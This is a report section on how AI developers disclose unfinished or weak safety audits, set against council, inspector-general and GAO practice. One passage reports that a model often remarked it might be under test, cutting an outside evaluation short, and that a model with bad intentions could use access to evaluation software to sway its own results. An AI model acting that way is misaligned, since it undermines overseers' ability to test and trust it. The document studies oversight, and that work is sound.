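In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned opinions in registration statements, the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors could be misled because they would expect the company to have made some inquiry. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are effective" after cancelling the audit meant to check them.

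### When silence misleads

If the hypothetical developer publishes nothing about its auditors, it probably doesn't mislead anyone in the legal sense by staying silent about an unfinished audit, but the public still doesn't know that the audit is unfinished.

This changes once the developer makes a related claim. Suppose its website states that "an independent internal audit function tests our safety controls". The statement is true, but a reader would reasonably assume that the tests cover something as basic as incident reporting. The developer should either add that nobody has audited incident reporting or make a narrower claim. Boasting that the team completed all of its approved audits would be worse, since the board approved a smaller plan only because the team had too few auditors.

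An old promise can also mislead readers when the developer doesn't update it. If the developer announces in January that its auditors will do six audits that year and says nothing more, readers in December may assume that the auditors did all six. American courts disagree about when a company must update a statement that was true when it was made, but the developer could avoid the problem by adding one sentence to its next report saying how many audits it completed.

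A developer that has already missed a safety audit would risk a shareholder lawsuit if it warned investors only that it "may be unable to complete all planned safety audits". In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet over reports that described privacy failures only as a possibility. The shareholders alleged that Alphabet already knew a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' data.

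Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how a defensible statement can give readers the wrong impression. The public version was more definite than the private one about whether AI was making the company's research twice as fast. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

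Although none of this establishes that Anthropic broke any law, the public report left out the uncertainty readers needed to interpret the claim. An audit statement would have the same fault if it reported that auditors had found no failures in incident reporting but omitted that they had not looked for any.

### What developers have disclosed

When a developer discloses a problem with its checks, readers need to know whether it broke a commitment, ran a weak test or missed an audit. Breaking a commitment may or may not have been dangerous. A weak test may have failed to detect a dangerous capability. A missed audit means that nobody independent has checked a control, though the control may still be working well.

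In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found four cases in which it had not met the policy's full requirements.

| What Anthropic disclosed | Kind of lapse | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit | Broken commitment | Extended the limit to six months |
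| It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy | Arguably a broken commitment, since the wording was ambiguous | Clarified the wording |
| Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Weak test | Began tracking such gaps |
| Evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish a sixfold safety margin | Broken commitment and weak test | Noted the problem in the new policy |

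The late evaluations are the easiest lapse to understand and probably the least important. Anthropic explained that its teams used the three days to improve the tests, and a better test is worth a short delay. The missing techniques could matter more. One of them, best-of-N, lets a model try a task several times and counts its best attempt. Testers who allow only one attempt could underestimate what a criminal could get from the model by trying repeatedly.

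The safety margin was meant to show that a model would stay below a danger threshold even with six times as much effective computing power. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently predict this with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, which describes each lapse, its likely effect and the company's response. However, the disclosure is weakened because Anthropic judged its own lapses, finding that all four posed minimal risk. It also changed or clarified its policy in three cases and its working practice in only one. The policy changes may have been sensible, since a deadline should not force testers to rush. An independent auditor could have told readers whether the rules needed fixing or Anthropic was excusing its failure to follow them.

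Some disclosures in 2026 were about tests that had become harder to run well. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk so that it didn't have to rely on those assessments alone. This is good practice when a test is weak, because readers learn that the evidence is thin and what the company did to compensate.

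Anthropic's system card for the same model, which describes its testing at release, disclosed that Apollo Research ended its brief check of the model early, without giving a formal assessment. The model often remarked that it might be in a test, and Apollo thought designing experiments to get around this would take too long. The system card also disclosed that Anthropic staff, under time pressure, had used the model to help debug the company's evaluation software. Anthropic thought this posed little risk with this model, but recognised that a model with bad intentions could use such an opportunity to influence its own results.

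Outside evaluators have also described the limits of their work. In its summary of a test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR said it had examined the model's ability to speed up AI research and had not assessed its alignment, so readers know not to take the summary as evidence that the model is well behaved. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR also disclosed that its agreement with Anthropic was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

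METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete data. Readers of a report on a shortened investigation need to know what the investigators hadn't yet received, as well as how long they spent.

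None of these discloses that an internal audit went unfinished. No frontier developer appears to have published an audit plan for its safety controls, so outsiders couldn't tell if a planned audit never took place. Anthropic has promised to report departures from the safeguards described in its last Risk Report, but that might not cover a missed audit if no Risk Report had described the audit.

### The dispute over editorial control

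A developer could promise to publish the limits of its audits and then edit the statement until it contained little information. Outside evaluators faced this problem in October 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

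Reuters then reported that the two companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Possible precautions included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Reuters also saw a contract that prevented an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

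Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that when it had worked with an evaluator before, the evaluator controlled its own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it normally redacts confidential information and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

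These replies only partly rebut the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports, and OpenAI defended its right to remove material. Both companies have a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, but a commercially valuable fact may also be essential for judging a model's risk. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former American science envoy, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators who hope to be invited back may remove material without being asked.

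One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had begun to shift by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, which can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

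METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. When one of these evaluators publishes no report, it is hard to tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic refused permission.

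METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed on 5 November under different terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The redactions were heavy, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least see how much of the support for its conclusions is missing. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off and promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

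OpenAI's agreement with Apollo deals more directly with unfinished work. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, "we can say so and explain how that limits our conclusions".

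In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research regards this right to explain its conditions and limits as essential. The right would be just as valuable for internal auditors. A board has good reason to keep some evidence private, but it should let the chief audit executive tell readers that evidence is missing and how this affects the conclusion. It should also commit to a publication date before it knows the results. Otherwise, it could publish statements after good years and skip the bad ones.

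### A specimen statement

In this example, the invented developer followed the combined plan from the previous section in 2027. One thing went wrong during the year: a supplier refused to let the outside firm examine its test environment. In January 2028, the board might publish this statement:

> Our auditors have identified eight areas of safety control. Based on our risk assessment, six of them needed audits in 2027, which would have taken about 620 auditor-days. Our audit team had 420. The board decided not to hire another auditor in 2027 and approved a smaller plan.

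| Area | What happened in 2027 | Last audit before 2027 | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Audit finished in April; it relied partly on an outside evaluator's tests | None | Reasonable |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Audit finished in July | None | Reasonable |
| Model-weight security | Audit finished in September | None | Reasonable |
| Release decisions | Audit finished in November | None | Reasonable |
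| Suppliers' test environments | Outside firm examined two of three suppliers by October; the third refused access | None | Reasonable for two suppliers, none for the third |
| Incident reporting | No audit | None | None |
| Staff reporting channel | No audit; due in 2028 | None | None |
| Training records | No audit; due in 2029 | None | None |

> The auditors found one serious weakness, in the monitoring of internal AI agents. Managers fixed it in October, and the auditors retested it in November. The other controls they and the outside firm examined worked as intended. We do not know whether staff report all serious incidents, or whether those reports reach the board. The number of incidents in our latest risk report may therefore be too low. Because of this gap, our auditors give no opinion on our safety controls as a whole. Until the audit of incident reporting is complete, managers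 must keep all incident records, and a director will read every incident report each month. We have stopped testing models at the supplier that refused access. The audit of incident reporting will start in March 2028. We will publish its conclusion by 31 July 2028 or explain here why it is late. Our chief audit executive has checked this statement against her report to the board.

The statement is short enough to go at the front of a risk report. It would be of little help to an attacker, because it doesn't name the supplier or describe the weakness, which managers had already fixed. It also discloses that the board chose not to hire another auditor. Many companies would want to omit that, but an outsider can't judge the gap in assurance without knowing whether the company tried to close it.

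Even with the interim measures, a director who reads every incident report won't know about incidents that nobody reported. The statement therefore still has to warn readers that the incident count may be incomplete.

A vaguer company might write:

> In 2027, our internal audit function completed more than 80% of the planned engagements in its risk-based programme of independent safety assurance. We moved some work into 2028 as priorities changed. We found no unresolved critical issues.

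The company could defend each sentence. Five audits out of six is 83%, if the unfinished work on suppliers counts as a completed audit. The board set the priorities, and managers fixed the one serious weakness the auditors found. But a reader would not learn that nobody had ever audited incident reporting, that a supplier had refused access, or that the auditors were unwilling to give an overall opinion. The last sentence is the most misleading, because the auditors could not have identified a critical issue in an area they never examined.

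Management will probably draft the published statement and may prefer to keep it vague. The audit charter could require the chief audit executive to confirm that the statement is consistent with her report to the board, and allow her to add a short correction if it isn't. If the board rejected her correction, it would at least do so knowing what her fuller report said.

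## How public bodies choose what to audit

No frontier AI developer appears to publish an audit plan for its safety controls, but many public bodies publish audit plans every year. Some of these plans come from internal audit teams, which work inside one organisation, such as a council, and report to its audit committee. In the United States, many federal departments have an inspector general, whose office audits and investigates the department and reports to both Congress and the department's head. A national audit office, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), is separate from the departments and works for the legislature.

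Council auditors choose most of their work by risk. Laws determine much of what an inspector general does. Most of the GAO's work comes from laws and congressional committee requests, though it can also start work on its own initiative. Britain's National Audit Office has more freedom, because its head can reject Parliament's proposals for value-for-money studies after considering them.

### One council's plan

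English councils have a legal duty to run an effective internal audit. Rotherham Council's *Internal Audit Plan 2026/27* sets out 1,038 days of work for a team of about seven. To choose this work, the auditors drew on the council's risk registers, earlier audits, outside inspectors' reports, postponed work and the views of senior managers. They also talk regularly to auditors at nearby councils about new risks. Auditors at AI developers could do the same, since more than one company had trouble with cybersecurity tests in 2026.

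Rotherham Council's internal audit team gives each possible audit a priority, according to the audit committee's minutes (*Internal Audit Plan 2026-27*). "Very high" audits need to happen within the year, and "high" ones are those the team would like to do. Medium and low ones go on a reserve list, which the team reviews after six months to see whether any of the risks have changed.

The plan lists only the audits the team selected, not the whole audit universe. The five directorates (the council's main departments) have 32 audits between them, 14 rated very high and 18 high. Twenty-two cite an entry in a risk register and ten don't, so the auditors were not simply copying the managers' registers.

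The plan gives no numerical scores or reasons for the priorities, which makes some of them hard to understand. An audit of how the council detects cyberattacks is rated high, while one of a café and security at two country parks is rated very high. Something may already have gone wrong at the parks, but a reader can't tell. An AI developer that publishes its plan should include a sentence explaining each rating.

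| Work | Days in 2025/26 | Days in 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits in the five directorates | 500 | 514 |
| Reviews across the whole council, including data analysis | 90 | 140 |
| Investigations and other work against fraud | 210 | 220 |
| Checks on grants | 60 | 44 |
| General follow-up time and advice to project boards | 45 | 45 |
| Contingency | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 980 | 1,038 |

The plan allots days to each directorate rather than to each audit, but 514 days for 32 audits averages about 16 days each. The six audits due in the invented developer's first year would take 620 days at full depth, or about 103 each, but its team has only 420 days. Some council audits, such as those of gas servicing, check records against well-known legal requirements, whereas auditors of capability evaluations would have to work out part of their method first. A developer's board therefore shouldn't expect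 its auditors to finish as many audits as a council's team does.

Six of the 14 very high priority audits are follow-ups of earlier ones that gave only partial assurance. This is a good use of time, because an audit achieves little if nobody fixes what it found. But even high priority follow-ups can be late. The follow-up on the council's music service had already slipped from 2024/25.

The council's plan sets aside 75 days, or 7% of the total, for contingencies. For the invented developer, 7% of its 420 available days would be about 30 days. That is roughly half the time needed for one ad hoc review of its test environments, so an AI developer probably needs a larger reserve than a council.

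Rotherham's plan also assumed a full team, although one auditor had retired and the council had not yet hired a replacement. Councillors asked whether the team could deliver the plan and were told it could if recruitment succeeded. If the post stayed empty all year, the team could lose 130 to 150 days, about twice its contingency. The committee approved the plan, which was reasonable because recruitment was well advanced, but it would have been useful to know which audits would be dropped first if the post stayed empty.

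For technical IT audits, Rotherham buys time from a specialist team at Salford City Council that serves councils across northern England and north Wales. AI developers could share scarce specialists in the same way, but they would worry much more about protecting their secrets because they compete with one another far more than councils do.

Elected politicians influence the plan without dictating it. Councillors on the audit committee approve it, and it includes an audit of a waste project partly because of queries from the Cabinet, the council's group of leading councillors.

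### What inspectors general have to audit

The US Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Annual Plan Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts audit work in a strict order. The office first does audits required by law, such as those of financial statements and information security. It then takes on requests from Congress, Treasury managers and others. It uses any remaining resources for audits it chooses itself in the highest-risk areas, which for 2026 include cyber threats, cryptocurrency and the department's adoption of AI. It aims to finish every mandated audit on time but sets no such target for the audits it chooses itself.

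Many requests fit audits the office has already planned, so it only has to change the timing or scope of those audits. It considers requests in new areas carefully before deciding whether to accept them. Internal auditors face similar pressure. Standard 9.4, as reproduced by the Port of Los Angeles, requires the chief audit executive to tell the board and senior management about conflicting demands, such as a request to replace a planned assurance audit with advice. For example, the head of research at an AI developer might want the auditors to help design a release procedure instead of checking the last five releases.

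The Commerce Department inspector general's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) labels each of its 23 projects "mandatory" or "discretionary". Eleven (48%) are mandatory, meaning that laws, regulations or special funding require them. The plan doesn't estimate how many days each project will take, so the mandatory share of staff time could be quite different. Nine of the 11 mandatory projects are about how the department manages spending. Only two of the nine projects on technology and public services are mandatory.

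Mandates protect important audits from managers who would rather avoid them, but can also keep auditors busy with less important work. Both departments' auditors must do work under the Geospatial Data Act, a law on how agencies manage mapping data. Commerce's audit of its controls on advanced computing exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia is discretionary, so it would be easier to drop if money ran short.

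Suppose a law required the invented developer to audit its training records and staff reporting channel every year. These have the lowest scores in its audit universe, but auditing them would take 70 of its 420 days. That would leave 350 days, and auditing the three units with an impact of 5 takes 410. Requiring an annual audit of model-weight security would make more sense, because a team trying to maximize its total score might otherwise repeatedly omit it. Lawmakers who want to mandate safety audits should probably choose a few controls whose failure would be disastrous and leave the rest of the plan to the auditors.

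Events can also trigger an auditor's legal duties. Federal law gives Treasury's inspector general duties when certain banks fail, so the office has more work when banks are in trouble. A similar rule could require an audit whenever an AI developer loses control of its agents, so the developer's board would not have to decide whether the incident deserved one.

Congress sometimes funds audits when it creates the risk they cover. In fiscal year 2020, it gave Treasury's inspector general $35 million to audit and investigate a new coronavirus relief fund. An AI developer's board could similarly approve extra auditor-days in the decision that allows a large new deployment of internal agents. The board should make sure the money lasts as long as the risk. The inspector general's office still has pandemic programmes in its 2026 plan but expected to use up the relief-fund money before the end of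 fiscal year 2026.

Inspectors general also adjust their plans during the year. According to Accounting Today's *TIGTA makes plans for IRS investigations next year*, the inspector general for tax administration had nearly 100 reviews under way or planned for 2026, and changes its programme in response to new issues and requests from Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general published its plan on 12 March, more than five months into the fiscal year, and still expected to add projects.

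Congress can also have an auditor keep overseeing work that moves elsewhere. USAID OIG's *FY 26-27 Oversight Plan* explains that a 2026 spending law kept the office in charge of overseeing foreign aid programmes that USAID, the American aid agency, used to run. An AI developer that moves a risky project to a parent company or subsidiary would need a similar rule, or the project could be left out of every audit universe.

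### The GAO's High-Risk List

Every two years, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes a list of government operations that are seriously vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement, or that need to be transformed. The 2025 edition of this *High-Risk Series* has 38 areas, including the Pentagon's finances, cybersecurity and public health emergencies. The list influences other bodies' audit plans, although it isn't an audit plan itself. The Commerce Department's inspector general, for example, considers it when choosing projects.

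The GAO has had written criteria for its high-risk list for more than 25 years. *Determining Performance and Accountability Challenges and High Risks* (2000), issued as a draft, has separate criteria for adding and removing areas. Gene Dodaro, then head of the GAO, told Federal News Network that the GAO considers possible harm to public health, safety, the economy, national security or important public services. It also considers how much money is at risk, which must be at least $1 billion.

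It isn't clear from his account whether an area must meet both tests. An opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing described them as alternatives, so that an area could have either $1 billion at risk or a risk to something like public safety. Treating them as alternatives would work much better for AI, because a list that required a dollar figure might leave out the worst risks, such as a pandemic.

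The GAO uses five criteria to judge whether an area has improved enough to leave the list. If the invented developer put incident reporting on a similar list, its board could ask:

- **Leadership commitment:** Do senior executives support fixing it?
- **Capacity:** Does the incident team have enough people and money?
- **Action plan:** Has somebody worked out what needs to change?
- **Monitoring:** Does anyone check whether the changes are working?
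- **Demonstrated progress:** Do staff now report incidents they would previously have kept quiet about?

The last question matters most, because a company can satisfy the first three without making anything safer. Government agencies often fall short on the second question too. Twenty areas are on the GAO's list partly because agencies have too few staff or lack the right skills.

The GAO has since removed or narrowed about 53% of the areas it has ever listed. Others have stayed on the list for decades, including federal property management, which has been there since 2003 and got worse between 2023 and 2025. Listing a problem can therefore keep attention on it without solving it.

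The GAO estimates that action on high-risk areas produced about $84 billion in financial benefits over those two years. The estimate deserves some caution because the GAO encouraged that work itself. The GAO also acknowledges that better public services and other benefits can't be measured in dollars. An AI developer's auditors would find it even harder to prove their worth, because their greatest success might be preventing a disaster.

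### What the Standards change for public bodies

Public bodies follow the same Global Internal Audit Standards as companies, with some adjustments. *How to Implement the Global Internal Audit Standards in the Public Sector* (2025), a joint paper by the Institute of Internal Auditors and its European confederation, explains the adjustments.

The "board" can be a group of elected officials or political appointees or, if an organisation has no governing body, the person who runs it. Reporting to that person may be unavoidable in a small agency, but it means the auditors answer to someone whose decisions they may need to criticise. An AI developer has a board of directors, so it cannot justify this arrangement in the same way.

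A legislature may set the audit budget, so the chief audit executive may have nobody inside the organisation to ask for more money. The executive must still report the effects of a shortage. If a law prevents auditors from following part of the Standards, they must follow the rest and disclose the conflict. An AI developer's auditors might need this rule if, for instance, secrecy laws kept them from seeing a government test of a model.

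Elections can change what public auditors need to know, because a new council may start programmes that nobody on the audit team understands. The Institute also suggests that public auditors consider the public's views when planning. Auditors at AI developers have good reason to do the same, because many of the failures they look for would harm outsiders. Before settling the year's plan, they could ask biosecurity experts or hospital security teams what worries them.

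In Britain, the Standards have applied to local government since 1 April 2025, together with an application note that adapts them to the UK public sector and a Code of Practice for the Governance of Internal Audit. The code covers what councils should provide for their auditors, such as a supportive audit committee and enough resources. An outside assessment in 2025 found that Rotherham council's internal audit team generally conformed to the Standards as applied in the UK public sector, the highest rating that CIPFA, the public finance accountancy body, awards.

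Rotherham's head of internal audit gives an overall opinion every year on the council's governance, risk management and controls. This opinion supports the council's annual governance statement, so when the auditors plan their work, they consider how much they need to do to support an opinion, as well as which risks are largest.

Requiring an overall audit opinion would be useful for AI developers. If the invented developer's board wanted such an opinion on its safety controls, it would have to pay for enough audits to support one. A team that only worked down a list of risks until its audit days ran out might never do enough. However, the requirement could tempt auditors to give an opinion based on too little evidence, so they must be free to decline.

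### How AI developers compare

| | Council internal audit | US inspector general | GAO | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the mandate | National law and the audit charter | Congress | Congress | The board, through a charter; few laws mention internal audit |
| Who appoints the auditor | The council | At the Treasury, the president with the Senate's consent | The president with the Senate's consent | The board authorises the appointment, if the developer follows the Standards |
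| Right of access | Legal right to documents and explanations | Legal right, with power to issue subpoenas; some exceptions | Legal right to agency records | Depends on the charter and on management's cooperation |
| Publication of the plan | Yes, with days for each area | Yes, with a list of projects | Publishes the High-Risk List every two years | No known safety audit plan |
| Speed of change | Usually months or years | Usually months or years, faster in a crisis | Some problems last for decades | Major new models every few months |
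| Scale of harm | Local, but can include deaths | National, often financial | National, including health and security | Could be global |

The main difference is that public auditors get their mandates and access from law, while an AI developer can decide how much of either to give its auditors. Even so, the Treasury Secretary can block audits that need certain sensitive information, such as details of an ongoing criminal investigation. But the Secretary must give the reasons in writing, and the inspector general must send them to Congress. A developer that refused its auditors access to model weights could follow the same procedure, with the reasons going to its board.

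Appointment by a president doesn't guarantee independence either. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and when the Treasury office wrote its 2026 plan, a deputy was doing the inspector general's job. A published plan lets outsiders see whether a new leader drops an awkward audit, and it would do the same at a developer whose board had just replaced its chief audit executive.

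The comparison is weaker for the risks themselves. Public auditors have mostly dealt with money, services and compliance with rules. They do audit matters of life and death, such as Rotherham's electrical safety checks, but a failure there would usually harm one household or building. The GAO's list includes the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons because of how it manages contracts and programmes, though the agency could be involved in a far larger disaster. A good record in that kind of audit is only indirect evidence that auditors could judge a safeguard against biological weapons.

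The risks that public bodies audit also tend to change more slowly than those at AI developers. A council's gas safety duties will probably look much the same next year. At their 2024 pace, AI developers would release six or seven major models between one High-Risk List and the next. Rotherham's six-monthly check of its reserve list would be too infrequent for controls that change with every model, such as capability evaluations. A developer could check its own list every quarter and before each major release, and keep an annual cycle for subjects that change more slowly, such as staff training.

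## What public bodies publish when audits go unfinished

English councils publish two kinds of audit opinion every year. The council's head of internal audit gives an opinion on how well the council is run, and an outside auditor gives one on its accounts. Both auditors sometimes run short of time, staff or evidence, but the outside auditors report this to the public much more clearly.

### The annual internal audit opinion

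The Chartered IIA treats an overall opinion from the head of internal audit as mandatory for public bodies and financial firms. It encourages other organisations to get one, so an AI developer could choose whether to ask for it.

North East Lincolnshire Council's *Head of Internal Audit Annual Covering Report 2024/25* (2025) lists what the head of internal audit had to give the audit committee that year:

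- an overall opinion
- a summary of the work behind it, including any work by others that the auditors relied on
- a statement of whether the team followed professional standards, with the results of its quality checks

Many councils use four grades of assurance. "Substantial" means the controls are sound and staff apply them consistently, and "reasonable" means they are generally sound but have some gaps. "Limited" means there are significant weaknesses, and "no assurance" means there are fundamental ones. The terms vary, and Rotherham's auditors, for example, use "partial". CIPFA's *Internal Audit Engagement Opinions* proposed common definitions for individual audits because public bodies had none.

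These grades could easily confuse a reader who knows the terms outside practitioners use. To the IAASB, "limited assurance" means the practitioner did less work, but in a council's report it usually means the auditors did enough work to find serious weaknesses. "No assurance" is even more confusing, because a reader could take it to mean either that a control has failed or that nobody looked at it. An AI developer should report the state of each control separately from the strength of the evidence, with labels such as "examined, with serious weaknesses" and "not examined" that would be hard to mix up.

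### When the auditors did too little work

The head of internal audit has to judge whether the evidence covers enough of the council to support an annual opinion, because no fixed number of audits or days guarantees that it does. This judgement became harder during the pandemic, and CIPFA responded with its *Guidance for Head of Internal Audit Annual Opinions 2020/21*.

Under CIPFA's guidance, the head of internal audit considers the team's completed work and any other sources of assurance that seem reliable. If these aren't enough, the head should publish a limitation of scope that explains the position and its effect on the annual opinion. The effect is the more useful part, because a list of cancelled audits would leave readers to work out whether they could still rely on the opinion. The guidance also sets out steps for the leadership team and the audit committee, which is sensible because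 auditors can't fix a staff shortage on their own.

A shortage of audit resources doesn't always lead to a limited opinion. Telford & Wrekin Council's *Internal Audit Annual Report 2024/25 & the Audit Committee Annual Report 2024/25* reports that postponed audits and resource problems in the internal audit team cut the plan to 422 days. The team did 93% of the planned work and moved some of the rest to the next year. The chief internal auditor still gave reasonable assurance, based on the team's audits, managers' progress on earlier recommendations and assurance from other sources.

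If the 93% refers to the reduced plan, the team delivered roughly 392 days. Readers would also need the number of days in the original plan to see how many were lost to the shortage.

In the specimen statement, the fictional AI developer's auditors had almost as many days as the council's team but declined to give an overall opinion. The council team's decision to give one and the developer's team's decision not to could both be right, because an established council team can draw on years of earlier audits and the developer's team had none.

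The weak point in this system is that the head of internal audit judges whether her own team has done enough. Admitting that it hasn't could embarrass her and her employer. An audit committee could test her judgement by asking her, before the year starts, which audits are essential.

### How council accounts fell behind

In 2015-16, 97% of English local bodies published audited accounts on time, but for 2019-20 only 45% did, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Spending watchdog warns on backlog of audit opinions in local government*. The National Audit Office found that councils' finance teams and audit firms were short of experienced staff. The audit work was growing, and few auditors found it an attractive career. These problems began before the pandemic, which made them worse.

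EY's *From reset to recovery* (2026) lists increasingly complex accounts and fragmented leadership of the audit system as further causes. EY audits about a fifth of English local government, so it knows the problem well, but it has an interest in how much blame falls on audit firms.

Auditors' habits probably worsened the backlog. PSAA appoints auditors for most councils, and its *Compliance with Contractual requirements* explains that auditors who missed a publication date generally kept working until they could give an opinion. This was conscientious, but it kept staff from starting new audits. By September 2023, 918 opinions were outstanding. A year later, 518 were still outstanding, at 284 bodies.

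The UK government then set legal deadlines, known as backstop dates. The regulations took effect on 30 September 2024, according to *Local Audit Backlog Disclaimed Opinions*, a briefing from the audit regulator, the FRC. Councils had to publish audited accounts for every year up to 2022/23 by 13 December 2024, whether or not their auditors had finished. Auditors who hadn't gathered enough evidence by then had to disclaim an opinion. Later years have later deadlines, and the next is 31 January 2027, for the 2025/26 accounts.

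### The number of disclaimers

The table combines figures from PSAA (2024) and PSAA (2026). It counts only disclaimers that auditors attributed to a deadline, as of that deadline.

| Financial year | Deadline | Audits | Disclaimers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 13 December 2024 | 487 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 2019/20 | 13 December 2024 | 478 | 10 | 2.1% |
| 2020/21 | 13 December 2024 | 474 | 33 | 7.0% |
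| 2021/22 | 13 December 2024 | 467 | 110 | 23.6% |
| 2022/23 | 13 December 2024 | 467 | 205 | 43.9% |
| 2023/24 | 28 February 2025 | 459 | 217 | 47.3% |
| 2024/25 | 27 February 2026 | 457 | 188 | 41.1% |

The first deadline alone produced 361 disclaimers, and the three deadlines together produced 766.

Councils' audit results improved in the latest year. Opinions that auditors qualified because of the deadline rose from 8 to 43, while clean opinions rose only from 179 to 183. The rise in qualified opinions is progress because a qualified opinion leaves only part of the accounts in doubt.

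The total of 188 will probably grow. Auditors delivered 31 more opinions for 2023/24 in the year after its deadline, and 26 of them were disclaimers, which brought the number of disclaimers for that year to 243. For 2024/25, auditors had yet to deliver 36 opinions at the deadline and 19 at the end of May, according to PSAA's May 2026 figures.

Alison McGovern, the local government minister, put the share of disclaimers for 2024/25 at about 45% in *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop* (McGovern, 2026). She seems to have counted only published opinions, while PSAA's 41% includes unfinished audits in the total. Both figures are defensible, but tracking the trend requires using the same one every year.

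### Why recovery takes years

A disclaimer makes the next audit harder. Suppose a council's books show reserves of £40 million at the start of the year and £37 million at the end. Auditors would normally accept last year's audited £40 million and check the £3 million decrease. If nobody audited the £40 million, auditors could confirm every payment made during the year and still not know whether the council has £37 million.

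EY therefore expects a typical council to take three years to recover, with a disclaimer in the first year, a qualified opinion in the second and a clean one in the third. Many will take longer. Stoke-on-Trent has had a disclaimer every year since 2020/21, and councillors heard in April that a full audit could be three more years away (Corrigan, 2026, *Stoke-on-Trent City Council receives ‘disclaimed’ audit opinion*). EY warns that some councils may never recover all the missing assurance.

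The government first hoped to confine most deadline-related disclaimers to the accounts up to 2024/25. In December 2025, McGovern (2025) conceded that many bodies would also get them for 2025/26 and 2026/27. She now aims to clear them by the end of 2027/28. MHCLG's *Ministerial letter to local bodies* lists the auditors' explanations: significant errors at some bodies, trouble getting evidence, too few auditors and the complexity of the old backlogs. A deadline can stop work on an old audit without fixing the shortage of auditors or supplying the missing evidence.

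Some of an AI developer's audit gaps would be easier to close. Auditors who skipped model-weight security last year can check everyone who has access to the weights today without reconstructing last year's list. But they may never be able to rule out that somebody copied the weights during the unaudited year, and a stolen copy stays dangerous no matter how good the controls later become.

### What readers lost and what they gained

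Councillors set budgets from these accounts, and residents use them to hold councillors responsible. EY points out that if a council wrongly records money it can't spend as spendable, its finances will look stronger than they are. If the auditor issues a disclaimer, readers can't tell whether this has happened. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, planned to say in a February 2026 speech that local taxpayers were "not getting the most basic form of financial accountability", according to the office's *Step change needed in government financial management*.

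Missing council audits also contributed to the National Audit Office's refusal, now for three years running, to give an opinion on the accounts of the British public sector as a whole (Civil Service World, *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year running*, 2026). An AI developer's audit gaps could affect other companies in a similar way if they built products on its models and relied on its safety claims.

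Disclaimers did get accounts published. By the end of August 2025, 99% of local bodies had published opinions for every year up to 2022/23. Residents could see the figures, with a warning that nobody had confirmed them, and auditors could turn to more recent years. Disclaimers also made it possible to count unfinished audits council by council. In *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*, the government names the bodies that miss the deadlines.

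Clackmannanshire Council's 2023/24 accounts in Scotland were nearly two years late, and Audit Scotland's *Collective leadership needed to tackle significant audit delays at Clackmannanshire Council* warns that the council's leaders were setting budgets and council tax without up-to-date financial information. A deadline might have made everyone face the problem sooner, although a disclaimer wouldn't have shown whether the council's figures were right.

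It is harder to show that disclaimers led to better audits, because the government was already planning reform when the first deadline arrived. The main result so far is the Local Audit Office, which opened on 1 December 2026 and will oversee councils' auditors. *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026) reports that ministers can ask the office to examine bodies that are persistently late or produce inadequate accounts, and that it will publish a summary of its findings. It is not yet known whether the office can ease the shortage of auditors.

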